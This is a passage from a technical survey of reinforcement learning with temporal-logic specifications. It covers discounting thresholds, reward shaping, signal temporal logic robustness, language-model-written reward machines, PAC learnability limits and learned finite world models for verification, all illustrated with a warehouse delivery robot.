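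The threshold also depends on details unrelated to safety. If the robot's controller acts ten times as often, the routes take 200 and 100 steps, and the threshold rises to about 0.9986. A discount of 0.99, which was safe before, now gives the corridor a value of 0.13 and the shortcut 0.31, so the robot takes the shortcut. The threshold also rises as the routes' collision probabilities get closer. If the shortcut's were 0.03, the original robot would need a γ above 0.999 to choose the corridor. Adding a reward of −1 for a collision lowers the original threshold to roughly 0.97, but then a designer is tuning reward values again, which the formula was supposed to make unnecessary.

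Alur and colleagues prove that this problem is general. If the environment stays as it is, no translation into discounted reward machines works for every LTL formula without knowledge of the transition probabilities. They also consider translations that modify the environment, as the product does. Even then, no translation into discounted rewards guarantees that a nearly optimal policy for the reward is nearly optimal for the formula, even for simple goals such as reaching a place or staying safe.

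Discounting by accepting visits instead of by time can weaken the trap. *Eventual Discounting Temporal Logic Counterfactual Experience Replay* (2023) introduced this scheme, and Shah builds on it. The reward for the first visit is worth γ, the second γ², and so on, regardless of how many steps pass between visits. The robot earns a reward only once, so the values become 0.98γ and 0.85γ, and the corridor has the higher value at every discount factor.

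For endless tasks the match is only approximate, because a run that visits the accepting state a few times and then fails still keeps the reward from those visits. Shah proves a bound on the error for a variant of this reward. If failing runs never reach an accepting state after step 100, a γ of about 0.9999 keeps the error in the satisfaction probability below 0.01, but in practice nobody knows that cutoff in advance.

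Under eventual discounting, a delivery after 2,000 steps also earns as much as one after 20, so the robot has no reason to hurry. Shah therefore adds a second reward for things like speed or energy, and multiplies the reward for the formula by a weight λ. If λ is large enough, the best policy for the sum is the most efficient of the policies most likely to satisfy the formula. For the robot, if each step carries a penalty and λ multiplies the probability of satisfying the formula, λ must be more than 10 / 0.13, or about 77, times the step penalty, which is the same threshold as for the hand-made reward.

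Shah treats λ as a setting to tune. In one simulated task, a moving point had to cycle through three coloured regions indefinitely while avoiding a fourth, and could collect bonuses along the way. With λ at 200, the learned policy completed no rounds on average and collected a bonus reward of about 70. At 300, it completed two rounds and collected 37.

### Logics that discount the future

Another response builds the discount into the meaning of the formula. Delgrange favours a logic by Luca de Alfaro, Thomas Henzinger and Rupak Majumdar, in which a formula has a value between 0 and 1 instead of being true or false. "Eventually delivered" has value γⁿ if the first delivery comes at step n. "Always no collision" has value 1 if there is never a collision, and 1 − γⁿ if the first one comes at step n. Discounted LTL applies the same idea to LTL and lets the designer attach discounts to individual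 operators.

Suppose the robot's specification discounts the delivery but not the collisions. A collision-free delivery at step n is then worth γⁿ, and the table above shows the formula's average value. The reward now always matches the specification. The shortcut is the right choice at γ = 0.98 because the formula now gives earlier deliveries more value.

Suppose the robot has a 2 per cent chance of breaking down for good at every step. Then 0.654 and 0.694 are the probabilities of a collision-free delivery before a breakdown, and the shorter route is better because it leaves less time to break down. If the real robot hardly ever breaks down, a manager who reads the formula as a limit on collisions will misunderstand it. A discounted "always" is even easier to misread. With a discount factor of 0.99, a robot that is certain to crash at step 20 scores 0.18, while one that is certain to crash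 at step 300 scores 0.95.

In exchange, the designer gets a specification that an agent can learn to satisfy from a limited amount of experience. At a γ of 0.99, nothing after step 459 can change the value by more than 0.01, so trips of that length are enough to estimate it. Ordinary LTL has no such cut-off, and for most of its formulas no algorithm can guarantee a nearly optimal policy after a bounded number of samples. According to Delgrange, the logic of de Alfaro and colleagues keeps much of LTL's expressiveness.

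The verifier has to use the discounted meaning too. If the learner maximises the discounted value at 0.98 while the verifier requires an ordinary satisfaction probability of 0.95, the learner will keep proposing the shortcut, which the verifier will reject every time.

### Rewards from the margin of satisfaction

Signal temporal logic, which compares measured quantities with thresholds, allows a richer reward. Its robustness score measures how far a run is from violating the formula, or from satisfying it if the run fails. A condition such as "clearance > 0.2" has the score clearance − 0.2. "And" and "always" take the smallest score of their parts, while "or" and "eventually" take the largest. For the robot's formula

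(clearance > 0.2) U[0,30] (bench_distance < 0.1)

the score is the best, over all moments up to 30, of the smaller of two margins: the bench margin at that moment and the worst clearance margin so far. Suppose the robot never comes closer than 0.5 metres to an obstacle (not counting the bench) and stops 0.04 metres from the bench. Its score is the smaller of 0.3 and 0.06, which is 0.06. A run that passes a shelf at 0.15 metres scores at most −0.05.

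This score gives a failing learner a measure of how badly it failed, unlike a single 1 at the end. But only the smallest margin counts, a weakness researchers call shadowing. If the robot above keeps 0.8 metres from the shelves instead of 0.5, its score is still 0.06. The bench margin can never exceed 0.1, so clearance beyond 0.3 metres never raises the score.

Singh and Saha (2025), in *Reward Generation for Model-Free Reinforcement Learning from Formal Specifications*, replace the minimum with a smoother combination they call SSS. For n scores ρ₁, …, ρₙ joined by "and", with δ the difference between the largest and the smallest, it is

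(ρ₁ + … + ρₙ − δ · erf(μδ)) / n

Here erf is the error function, which rises smoothly from 0 towards 1, and μ is a parameter set to 0.3 in their experiments. The result lies between the minimum and the mean. It is 1.26 for the scores 1, 1 and 3, and 1.14 for the scores 1, 1 and 1.5, while the minimum is 1 in both cases.

They tested it on six simulated bodies that must move forward without, for instance, falling over. The hopper, a one-legged robot, had to exceed a speed of 0.5 at least once in every 15 time steps, and keep its height above 0.7 and its tilt below 1 throughout every 20. They used the same learning algorithm each time and changed only the scoring rule. The table gives the average distance covered in 100 test runs.

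| Body | Classical minimum | Best of three other scores | SSS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half-cheetah | 307.7 | 471.3 | 541.9 |
| Hopper | 12.1 | 14.0 | 17.3 |
| Ant | 35.0 | 40.0 | 85.0 |
| Walker | 8.6 | −0.1 | 18.7 |
| Swimmer | −1.6 | 0.8 | 7.2 |
| Humanoid | 6.7 | 18.4 | 26.8 |

On the five bodies with a safety requirement, all but the half-cheetah, the SSS controllers met it in every test run except one of the swimmer's. SSS looks clearly better for learning to move, but the 100 runs were done after training, so they do not measure how much the outcome varies when training is repeated. In another half-cheetah experiment with the same amount of training, SSS covered a distance of only 416, less than the best rival in the table, although that experiment may have used a different formula. Results also depend heavily on the thresholds. In another test with the hopper, a progress threshold of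 0.5 gave a distance of 20.7, while a threshold of 1 produced a controller that went nowhere and failed the safety requirement every time.

SSS gives up soundness, the property that a score is positive only when the formula holds. Suppose a robot must keep a clearance above 0.2 metres and a speed above 0.5 metres per second. A robot that scrapes along a shelf at 1.5 metres per second has margins of −0.2 and 1.0, and SSS gives it 0.17. A robot that meets both requirements with margins of 0.1 gets only 0.10. Singh and Saha argue that a reward doesn't need soundness, since a learner may reach good behaviour even if its score stays negative. Their results support this for walking and hopping. But a high SSS score is not evidence of safety, and they use the classical score to count safe runs.

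Qian and Mitsch, in *Reward Shaping from Hybrid Systems Models in Reinforcement Learning*, avoid part of this problem by using the margin only as a penalty. They start from a vehicle model that they have proved safe, and derive a monitor that checks whether each action stays within the model. While the monitor's condition holds, the agent receives only its ordinary reward for making progress. When the condition fails, they add the margin, which is then negative, to that reward. They point out that rewarding a large positive margin could make the agent overcautious, like a robot that stays in the middle of an empty hall because it is far from every shelf.

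The margins also mix units. A shortfall of 0.2 metres counts the same as one of 0.2 metres per second, though one may be much more dangerous. Qian and Mitsch rescale the margins with functions that preserve the sign, and suggest cubing violations to penalise them strongly. That only works for violations larger than one unit, since cubing shrinks smaller ones, turning a shortfall of 0.2 metres into 0.008.

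Robustness scores work badly for tasks that repeat forever. Shah notes that when a run is cut off, the score barely distinguishes an agent that has completed the cycle once from one that has completed it three times. Shah tried two robustness-based methods on two tasks, and neither method ever reached an accepting state.

### Shaping that leaves the best policy alone

A reward of 1 at the end of a trip has the opposite drawback, because the robot gets no feedback until it first succeeds. As a rough simplification, suppose the robot has three actions and exactly one is right at each step. Acting at random, it would get through the corridor about once in 3.5 billion attempts and through the shortcut about once in 59,000. It would therefore discover the dangerous shortcut long before the safe corridor.

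Reward shaping adds bonuses for progress, but a poorly chosen bonus can change which policy is best. Suppose the shortcut has a gate at its entrance, and the designer adds a reward of 0.2 for passing it because the gate is on the way to the bench. Without discounting, the shortcut is now worth 0.2 + 0.85 = 1.05, more than the corridor's 0.98.

Potential-based shaping prevents this. The designer chooses a function Φ, the potential, that estimates how promising each state of the product is, and adds to every transition the reward

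γ · Φ(next state) − Φ(current state)

When these extra rewards are discounted and summed over a run, the intermediate terms cancel. If Φ is 0 in the states done and failed, the sum is −Φ(initial state), which is the same for every policy, so the extra rewards cannot change the ranking of policies. In the example, Φ is 0.2 after the gate, so the robot loses the 0.2 bonus when the run ends. A delivery then brings 0.8 and a collision −0.2, and the shortcut is worth 0.2 + 0.85 × 0.8 − 0.15 × 0.2 = 0.85, the same as without the bonus.

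For a task with several stages, Φ can depend on the automaton state alone and rise with each completed stage. The delivery automaton has only one useful transition, so Φ also needs to depend on the robot's position, for example by growing as the remaining route to the bench gets shorter. A poor choice of Φ may slow learning, but it can't make the shortcut optimal.

Shah's method, CyclER, builds shaping rewards for Büchi automata. A search first lists the paths through the automaton that lead to an accepting state and the cycles that lead from one accepting state to another. After each training run, CyclER measures how much of each path or cycle the agent completed and rewards it for the one on which it got furthest. Each newly completed transition in a cycle of length k earns 1/k, so an agent that has visited two of three regions receives 2/3 instead of nothing. The agent can receive each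 reward only once between visits to accepting states, because otherwise it could collect reward forever by repeating a loop that never reaches one.

In three simulated tasks, policies trained with CyclER reached an accepting state 2.0, 1.8 and 2.6 times per run, averaged over five training runs. Policies trained with unshaped rewards never reached one and collected the side rewards instead. When there were no side rewards, they reached one 0.8, 0 and 0.6 times per run. In the two harder tasks, CyclER also used distances to the next target, so part of the gain there comes from robustness-style margins. Shah's guarantee that CyclER keeps the best policy is approximate and depends on the same limit on failing runs as the bound above.

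### Reward machines written by a language model

Someone still has to design the stages and their rewards. *ARM-FM* (Castanyer, Mohamed and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o, a language model, for this. Given a description of the task and an image of the environment, GPT-4o wrote a reward machine, along with a Python labelling function for each event and a short instruction for each machine state, such as "pick up a blue key". A second copy criticised the draft over several rounds, and a person could intervene. The learning agent received the current instruction, encoded as a list of numbers, along with its observation.

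They compared agents with and without these machines on several kinds of task:

- In MiniGrid, a set of small grid worlds, the agent had to find keys, open doors and move obstacles. On the three hardest tasks, the agent with a reward machine achieved a nearly perfect reward. An ordinary learner, a learner with a curiosity bonus and a language model that chose the actions itself all made no progress.
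- In Craftium, a three-dimensional world like Minecraft, the agent had to gather wood, stone and iron and then mine a diamond. With the machine it learned the whole sequence, while the same algorithm with a reward only for the diamond got almost nowhere.
- In Meta-World, a simulated robot arm did better with the machine than with the final reward alone on most of five tasks.
- In XLand-MiniGrid, where one agent learned up to ten tasks at once, success stayed high only if it had both the machine's rewards and the instructions. One agent also solved a new task made of familiar parts without further training.

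These are large gains on tasks that ordinary learners fail, though each result averages only three training runs. They show that intermediate rewards help a lot when the alternative is a single reward at the end. Castanyer and colleagues did not compare against reward machines or detailed rewards designed by people, so the results don't show whether a language model writes better reward machines than an expert.

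The language model also needed help. In one key-and-door task, it omitted the case where the agent drops the key. In another, it gave too few intermediate rewards, and a person suggested rewarding the agent for entering new rooms. In Meta-World, its reward values led the arm to grasp an object without moving it, until a person rescaled them. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and current models would probably make fewer such mistakes. Nobody corrected the 1,000 XLand machines, but their correctness was judged by another language model.

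Castanyer and colleagues sketch a proof that their machines preserve the best policy. The proof requires that no loop in the machine has a positive total reward, and that the final reward exceeds the total a run can earn without finishing. These conditions are too weak when outcomes are uncertain. The bonus of 0.2 at the shortcut's gate satisfies both, since it creates no loop and is smaller than the final reward of 1, but it still makes the riskier route optimal. MiniGrid's actions have predictable results, so this weakness matters less there than it would in a warehouse.

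The Meta-World machine, as printed, does not even meet the stated condition. It gives a reward of 0.20 for approaching the object and 0.40 for grasping it, then subtracts 0.40 and returns to its initial state when the arm lets go. Each loop therefore adds 0.20. An arm that could repeat this every three steps forever would collect about 6.9 at a discount of 0.99, while the machine gives at most 2.9 for finishing the task. Castanyer and colleagues do not report that any agent did this. The printed Craftium machine lists its rewards for stone, iron and diamond on transitions that it does not contain. A short program could find both errors by checking every transition and adding up the rewards around every loop. Castanyer and colleagues suggest formal verification of the machines as future work, and it seems worth doing before training starts.

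### Choosing among the rewards

The size of the automaton largely determines what is practical later, because its number of states multiplies that of the world model. The robot's task needs only three states, but a deadline of 30 steps splits "under way" into about 30, one for each step that remains. Visiting ten benches in any order takes 1,024 states, one for each set of benches already visited. Delgrange warns that the reward machines in some learnable alternatives to LTL become extremely large, which impedes verification.

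Dense rewards can require extra memory because they may depend on history that the product state doesn't record. Shah's largest automaton has 8 states, 35 transitions and 44 accepting cycles. A CyclER policy also observes which transitions the agent has used since the last accepting visit, so in principle a verifier has to distinguish up to 2³⁵ sets of used transitions, though real runs reach far fewer. A robustness reward for the hopper depends on the last 20 time steps. Potential-based shaping needs no extra memory if Φ depends only on the product state. The verifier can ignore the shaping rewards because they affect how fast the agent learns without changing what the formula means.

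For the delivery robot, the best choice therefore seems to be the three-state machine with a single reward of 1, shaped by the remaining distance to the bench. Trips are short and always end, so the designer can leave out the discount or set it very close to 1. With a discount of 0.999, the corridor is worth 0.96 and the shortcut 0.84, close to their true satisfaction probabilities. Robustness scores are more attractive when the task is mostly continuous movement, provided the verifier checks the original formula and not the smoothed score. A machine written by a language model can save the designer work, but someone should compare it with the approved formula. If both use the same basic facts, existing tools can compare them automatically by turning the formula into an automaton and searching for a sequence of labels that only the automaton or only the machine accepts.

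## Which specifications can be learned from a finite amount of experience

A reward that matches the formula makes the right policy optimal, but it doesn't determine how many trips the robot needs to find that policy. For most LTL formulas, that number depends on how rare the decisive events in the warehouse are, which the robot cannot know in advance.

### The PAC guarantee

A learner can always be unlucky with its samples, and it rarely finds the exact optimum, so theorists look for policies that are "probably approximately correct" (PAC). The user picks a tolerance ε and a failure probability δ. After N steps of experience, the algorithm must, with probability at least 1 − δ, return a policy whose satisfaction probability is at most ε below the best possible one. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, a robot choosing between the two routes must settle on the corridor with probability at least 0.95,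 because the shortcut's satisfaction probability of 0.85 is 0.13 below the corridor's 0.98.

The difficulty is in bounding N. In *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*, Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021) call a formula learnable if a single algorithm achieves this guarantee in every finite MDP, with an N that grows at most polynomially in the number of states, the number of actions, 1/ε and 1/δ. N may depend on the formula, but not on the transition probabilities, which the learner doesn't know.

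They prove that an LTL formula is learnable in this sense if and only if it is finitary, meaning that there is a fixed number of steps H after which every run has either satisfied or violated the formula, whatever happens later. "Delivered within 50 steps" is finitary. "Eventually delivered" is not, because a robot that is still driving after a million steps may yet deliver, and "never collide" is not, because the robot may yet crash. The robot's own formula, ¬collision U delivered, is not finitary either.

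### Two warehouses with the same data

The proof uses a pair of tiny environments. In warehouse terms, the robot waits at a jammed gate with two buttons. Each press of the first button opens the way to the bench with probability p, and each press of the second locks the gate for good with probability p. Otherwise, a press does nothing. A second warehouse has the buttons swapped. The task is "eventually reach the bench". A robot that keeps pressing the correct button succeeds with probability 1, however small p is, and a robot that keeps pressing the wrong one always fails.

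Until the gate moves, the robot's data look the same in both warehouses. The chance that it moves within N presses is 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ, or about 1 per cent if p is one in a million and N is 10,000. In the other 99 per cent of cases, the robot has to guess. Any policy's success probabilities in the two warehouses add up to 1, so a policy that is close to optimal in one is far from optimal in the other. So in at least one of the warehouses, the algorithm has at most about a 50.5 per cent chance of finding a good policy.

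Turning this around gives a minimum number of samples:

N ≥ log(2δ) / log(1 − p)

For δ = 0.05 and p of one in a million, N must be at least 2.3 million. For p of one in a billion, it must be at least 2.3 billion. Whatever N the designer fixes in advance, some value of p requires a larger one. A simulator that can start from any state doesn't help, since the calculation already assumes that the robot takes every sample at the gate.

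Yang and colleagues extend the argument to every formula that is not finitary. Each such formula has a pattern of labels that would determine whether the formula is satisfied if it repeated forever, but later events can still change the outcome after any finite number of repetitions. For "never collide", the pattern is ordinary collision-free driving. Yang and colleagues put this pattern in front of the gate and choose the labels behind it so that satisfying the formula is equivalent to reaching the bench. Alur and colleagues proved at about the same time that no PAC algorithm works for the whole class of safety formulas. Yang and colleagues' theorem is sharper because it determines whether each individual formula can be learned.

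They also tested 15 existing algorithms, which combined five ways of deriving rewards from a formula with three learning rules. In the two-button environment, they lowered p in steps from 0.1 to 0.001, allowed up to 100,000 samples, and measured how often the learned policy came within 0.1 of the optimum. For each p, the success rate rose from 0 towards 1 as the samples increased, but the rise took many more samples when p was small. A small grid world gave the same pattern. The algorithms did learn, but someone who doesn't know p cannot tell whether the algorithms have had enough samples.

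The theorem concerns the worst case. Alur and colleagues point out that existing algorithms often work well in practice, perhaps because realistic environments have more structure. The robot's two routes are an easy case, since even the corridor produces a collision about once in a thousand steps. But safety requirements often address much rarer events, such as a shelf that collapses once in a million steps, and for those the worst case seems quite realistic.

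### Why translating to a discounted reward does not help

PAC algorithms exist for discounted rewards, but Alur and colleagues' result on translations, discussed earlier, shows that under certain assumptions we cannot use them by translating the formula into such a reward. This is because tiny changes in probability can completely change the value of an LTL formula.

Suppose a robot must patrol forever without a collision. If its route has no collision risk, it satisfies the formula with probability 1. If the risk is one in a billion per step, it will eventually collide, so the probability is 0. The value of a discounted version of the formula with γ = 0.99 falls only from 1 to about 0.9999999.

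The robot can also choose a single risky manoeuvre that leaves it permanently safe half the time and otherwise ends in a crash. Under the formula, the patrol route is better in the first warehouse and the manoeuvre is better in the second. A translation that works without the transition probabilities must produce the same reward for both warehouses. Discounted values hardly differ between the two warehouses, so a policy that is optimal for that reward in one is nearly optimal for it in the other, but the policy cannot be nearly optimal for the formula in both.

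The argument needs three assumptions:

- The translation may use the states, actions, labels and formula, but not the transition probabilities. With them, one could choose a discount factor close enough to 1, like the 0.986 that the delivery robot needs.
- Each step in the translated environment takes at most one step in the real one. The proof also works for any fixed maximum, but Alur and colleagues left the unlimited case open. They note that simulating even one step might then take arbitrarily long.
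- A policy that is nearly optimal for the reward must be nearly optimal for the formula. This seems hard to give up, because a learner that stops after finitely many samples can usually guarantee only near-optimality.

### Paying with knowledge of the environment

One way round the theorem is to tell the algorithm something about the transition probabilities. *A PAC Learning Algorithm for LTL and Omega-Regular Objectives in MDPs* (Perez, Somenzi and Trivedi, 2023) does this for omega-regular objectives, which are all those a Büchi automaton can express, including all of LTL. The algorithm must be given the recurrence time T, a number of steps within which a run, with probability at least 1 − ε, enters a set of states it will never leave and visits each of them twice. After that, it is clear whether the run will satisfy the objective.

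The algorithm counts how often it has tried each action in each state of the product of environment and automaton. It treats every state-action pair it has tried fewer than k times as leading straight to success, which encourages it to explore unfamiliar parts of the environment. It computes the best policy in this optimistic model, follows that policy for T steps, updates the counts and repeats. It stops when it has tried every pair it could reach within T steps at least k times. The number of samples grows roughly as |S|³|A|T³/ε⁴, where |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions.

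That bound is polynomial, but it can still be enormous. In one test, an agent had to keep visiting two cells of a small grid while avoiding a trap. The product had 12 states and 4 actions, T was 19, and Perez and colleagues set ε to 0.05 and δ to 0.1. With these values, their formula for k requires about 71 million samples of each state-action pair, and the run took about 40 minutes. The theorem only guarantees a policy within 6ε (0.3 here) of the optimum. The learned policies were optimal in every run they observed, and far fewer samples were usually enough in a second test, so the bound is very loose.

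Someone also has to supply T, which Perez and colleagues show how to bound using the smallest positive transition probability. The bound is extremely weak; in the grid, where that probability is 0.2, it is about 22 billion steps instead of 19 steps. Other algorithms use the smallest probability directly. One of them, from 2019, stops when its time runs out and returns a policy and the ε it has achieved. Yang and colleagues warn that this ε can be 1, in which case the policy has no guarantee.

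Better algorithms can reduce the number of samples but not the need for such knowledge. Wagner, Witzman and Ong (2025), in *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning for Constrained Recurrence Objectives*, assume a simulator that can sample any action in any state. For reaching a goal, about B/ε² samples per state-action pair are enough, ignoring logarithmic factors. B is a bound on the average time a run takes to settle into states it will keep revisiting, under the slowest policy. At the jammed gate, B is 1/p, so knowing B means knowing how rare the decisive event is. For goals that the agent must reach infinitely often, their algorithm needs a further 1/p samples, where p is a lower bound on certain transition probabilities, and they prove that no algorithm can do much better.

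When a communication protocol makes random choices by design, an engineer can read the smallest probability from its description, but the smallest probability for forklifts would have to be a guess about events that nobody has yet seen.

### Paying with an unknown waiting time

An algorithm also doesn't need this knowledge if it only has to find the optimal policy eventually. Le, Wagner and colleagues (2024) proved this for LTL in *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives*, answering a question that Alur and colleagues had left open. They replace the discounted sum with the average reward per step over an endless run. For the delivery robot, a machine could give a reward of 1 on every step after a successful delivery and 0 otherwise. A successful run then has a long-term average of 1, however late the delivery came, so the corridor has a value of 0.98 and the shortcut 0.85,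 and discounting no longer distorts the ranking.

In general, the reward has to depend on the past. Le and colleagues give the example of a car that must visit a petrol station exactly once. If the reward depends only on the current move, a car that visits once and then drives around elsewhere has the same long-run average reward as a car that never visits. They therefore use a reward machine, which gives a reward of 1 per step once the run has reached a set of states where it can satisfy the formula forever, as long as the agent takes only actions that keep it in that set. The machine doesn't start with a list of possible transitions, so it has to record every transition seen so far, and its size can grow exponentially. If the designer knows which transitions are possible, even without their probabilities, a machine about as large as the formula's automaton is enough.

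This settles the first open problem in Alur and colleagues' paper, which was whether every LTL formula has a translation into average-reward machines that preserves the optimal policies. Le and colleagues also settle the fourth, on learning in the limit. Their algorithm solves a series of discounted problems. In round k, it uses a discount factor of 1 − 1/k, a tolerance of 1/k and a failure probability of 1/k². These failure probabilities have a finite sum, so with probability 1 only finitely many rounds fail. From some round onwards, every policy the algorithm returns is therefore optimal, but nothing indicates when that round has come.

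Palasamudram, Svoboda and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Reachability*, criticise this method for having no implementation and for giving no insight into when good policies appear. Their algorithm, for goals of reaching a state, runs in stages. Stage k uses 1/2ᵏ as its guess of the smallest transition probability, its tolerance and its failure probability. Once the guess is low enough and the tolerance is smaller than the gap between the best policy and the next best, each stage k returns an optimal policy with probability at least 1 − 1/2ᵏ.

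For the delivery robot, the gap between the routes is 0.13, and the tolerance is smaller than this from stage 3 onward. If the corridor's collision risk of about 0.001 per step is the smallest probability in the warehouse, the guess is low enough from stage 10 onward. The total chance of a wrong choice in stage 10 or any later stage is then at most 0.2 per cent. This describes convergence much more clearly, but identifying stage 10 requires the true probabilities, which the robot doesn't know, so it still can't tell when to stop.

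*Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives* (2025) describes a method that learns in one continuous run, for robots that cannot be reset repeatedly. It covers requirements that cannot be violated by the start of a run, however long, such as "always eventually return to the charger". Delivering without a collision is not such a requirement, because a single crash violates it.

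### Changing the task

Discounted logics restore the PAC guarantee, but they need more data the closer the discount factor γ is to 1. In Wagner and colleagues' comparison, the number of samples needed for general discounted rewards grows as 1/(1 − γ)³, so moving from 0.99 to 0.999 can multiply it by a thousand. Learning from a single reward at the end of a trip may take fewer samples.

For the delivery robot, a deadline seems better because a warehouse manager can understand it. The designer replaces "eventually delivered" with "delivered within 50 steps" and still requires no collisions. After 50 steps, every trip has either succeeded or failed. Both routes normally finish well within that time, so their satisfaction probabilities remain 0.98 and 0.85, and the corridor still leaves 30 steps for waiting.

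A deadline makes very rare events irrelevant, but no easier to learn. Even if the robot presses the right button at the jammed gate 50 times, the gate opens in only about 1 in 20,000 attempts. Every policy is therefore within 0.0001 of the optimum, so the PAC guarantee holds whichever button the robot presses. For a task with a deadline, such a guarantee is of little use unless the task is feasible in the time allowed.

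The deadline also enlarges the problem, since counting the steps multiplies the robot's state space by about 50. Yang and colleagues derive the following bound on the number of samples from an existing algorithm, leaving out logarithmic factors:

(|S||A|H³/ε² + |S|²|A|H⁴/ε) · log(1/δ)

Here |S| is the number of states in the product. With 100 warehouse states (and so about 5,000 product states), three actions, H = 50 and ε = 0.1, the second term alone is about 5 × 10¹⁵ steps. If the controller acts ten times as often, the deadline becomes 500 steps and H⁴ grows by a factor of 10,000. Extra structure can remove the number of states from such bounds. The survey *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists one such bound, d³H⁴/ε², where d is the number of features describing the environment, but it still grows with the fourth power of the horizon.

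These bounds cover every policy in every environment, and a designer choosing between two routes needs far less experience. By a standard bound on the error of an average, about 880 trips on each route are enough to pick one within 0.1 of the better one with 95 per cent confidence. But about 130 of the trips through the shortcut would end in a collision, so even this experiment should be run in a simulator.

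A deadline can also make the robot reckless. If a forklift blocks the way with five steps left, a risky dash is more likely to satisfy the formula than waiting. Once the deadline has passed without a delivery, the formula is false whether or not the robot collides with something. The designer can prevent this by limiting collisions separately, for instance by maximising the probability of delivery within 50 steps while requiring the robot to avoid collisions for 200 steps with probability at least 0.97. Wagner and colleagues study constraints of this kind, without deadlines, and find that learning with them takes no more samples than learning to reach a goal, up to logarithmic factors. With deadlines, extending the horizon from 50 to 200 steps would multiply H³ by 64 and H⁴ by 256.

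## Learning a world model that a verifier can handle

A warehouse seen through a camera has far too many states for a probabilistic model checker, which solves one equation for each state. The robot therefore needs a much smaller model, with perhaps a few thousand states, and a way to measure how much accuracy the smaller model loses.

### From a neural model to a finite one

In most neural world models, the latent state is a list of real numbers. This works well for generating imagined trips, but there are infinitely many possible states, and nothing ensures that a program can determine from a given state whether "collision" holds. One can still simulate thousands of imagined trips and count the collisions. This estimates the collision rate for one policy, but it easily misses rare failures and doesn't let a synthesis algorithm search for a better policy.

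Gelada, Kumar and colleagues (2019), in *DeepMDP*, worked out how to measure what such a compression loses. One of their examples is the video game Pong. A frame contains 33,600 pixel values, but a player needs only the positions and velocities of three objects. They train an encoder φ and a latent model together to reduce two errors, which they define for every state s and action a:

reward loss = | R(s, a) − R̄(φ(s), a) |

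transition loss = distance between the true distribution of φ(next state) and the prediction P̄(· | φ(s), a)

The bars mark the latent model's reward and transition functions. The distance is the Wasserstein distance, the least work needed to turn one distribution into the other, where moving some probability takes work equal to its amount times how far it moves.

Gelada and colleagues proved that if both losses are small for every state and action, the values computed in the latent model are close to the true ones. Nobody can measure a maximum over every state of a large environment, so they proved a similar result for local losses, which are averages over the states and actions that a policy visits. Training a DeepMDP as a side task greatly improved a standard learner's performance on Atari games. However, a DeepMDP's latent space is still continuous, and their way of training the transition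 loss assumes a deterministic environment.

In *Distillation of RL Policies with Formal Guarantees via Variational Abstraction*, Delgrange, Nowé and Pérez (2021) adapted the idea to finite latent spaces and random environments. Each latent state is a string of bits. Thirteen bits give 8,192 states, few enough for tools such as PRISM and Storm. The encoder copies the labels into some of the bits and learns to fill in the others. For the warehouse robot, one bit would hold "collision" and another "delivered", leaving eleven for the robot's position, its load and the forklifts.

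The encoder can therefore never merge a collision with a harmless state, and the automaton for ¬collision U delivered runs on latent states exactly as it does on real ones. But the encoder can merge an empty aisle with one where a forklift is about to come round the corner, because both have the empty label.

In a finite latent space, any two different states are treated as distance 1 apart, so the transition loss is the amount of probability the model assigns to the wrong next states. If the robot has a 0.016 chance of colliding at its next step in the shortcut and the model predicts no chance, the loss for that step is 0.016.

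### Training the model and a new policy together

The 2021 system is called a variational MDP. In 2023, Delgrange and colleagues replaced it with the Wasserstein auto-encoded MDP. Training starts from a policy that some ordinary reinforcement learning method has already produced. The system runs this policy in the environment and stores up to a million transitions, each made up of a state, an action, a reward and a next state. It then trains several networks at once on random batches of 128 transitions:

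1. The encoder turns the state and the next state into bit strings. A hard switch between 0 and 1 gives gradient descent nothing to work with, so during training each bit can take values in between, and the system rounds them afterwards. If the actions are continuous, such as motor torques, a second encoder maps them to a few latent actions.
2. The latent transition network predicts the next bit string from the current one and the latent action.
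3. A decoder reconstructs the original state, action and reward from the latent ones. Penalising its mistakes discourages the encoder from discarding useful information.
4. A new latent policy chooses latent actions from bit strings alone. The system runs it inside the latent model and compares the resulting transitions with the encoded transitions of the original policy.

The training objective is the sum of the reconstruction errors, the reward loss and two weighted Wasserstein distances. The first distance is the transition loss, and the second is between the latent policy's long-run behaviour in the latent model and the original policy's encoded behaviour. Reducing the second distance transfers the original policy's behaviour to the latent policy, a process called distillation.

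Computing these distances exactly is impractical, so two more networks estimate them. Each network scores both sets of samples and learns to make the average scores differ as much as possible, subject to a limit on how steeply the scores can change. The gap between the averages estimates the distance. These networks train at every step, while the rest of the system trains once every 5 to 20 steps, depending on the task.

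Distillation is necessary because the original policy reads sensor data that the latent model doesn't contain, so a model checker cannot run that policy inside the latent model. The latent policy can run both there and in the real environment. In the warehouse, the encoder would turn the sensor readings into bits, the latent policy would choose a latent action, and a decoder would turn that action into a motor command. The robot has to use the latent policy because the guarantees don't apply to the original.

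### What changed from the variational version

The variational version maximised a lower bound on the probability that the latent model gives to the observed runs. This objective uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence in place of the Wasserstein distance, so improving the objective did not necessarily improve the guarantee. The later version trains directly on the losses that appear in the guarantee.

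The older system also suffered from posterior collapse, in which the encoder maps every input to the same latent state. Such a model is easy to predict but useless. For the robot, everything between departure and arrival could become a single state called "under way". To prevent this, Delgrange and colleagues rewarded the encoder for using many latent states, gradually phased out that reward, and replayed transitions from neglected latent states more often. This preparation took up much of the training. On CartPole, a pole-balancing task, the real optimisation began only after about 400,000 steps. The Wasserstein version didn't collapse, needed none of these measures, and distilled policies up to ten times faster.

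The Wasserstein version also predicts random outcomes better. Suppose the robot's next step ends the trip, half the time with a delivery and half the time with a collision. A network that predicts each bit independently can at best give each a probability of 1/2. It therefore gives a probability of 1/4 to a delivery with a collision and 1/4 to neither, though neither of these outcomes can happen. The variational version had this defect, and rebuilding the transition probabilities afterwards by counting improved its loss estimates. The Wasserstein version predicts the bits one after another, each conditional on the earlier ones, and doesn't need this extra step.

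Delgrange and colleagues found it laborious to distil policies that are very sensitive to noise, such as those for robotics simulations, and this weakness matters for a warehouse.

### Bisimulation distance and the average error

To judge a latent model, we need a way to compare real states with latent ones. Two states are bisimilar if they have the same labels and rewards, and every action leads from both to bisimilar states with the same probabilities. This definition is too strict for learned models. For example, two corridor positions with collision risks of 0.0010 and 0.0011 are not bisimilar, although the difference hardly matters.

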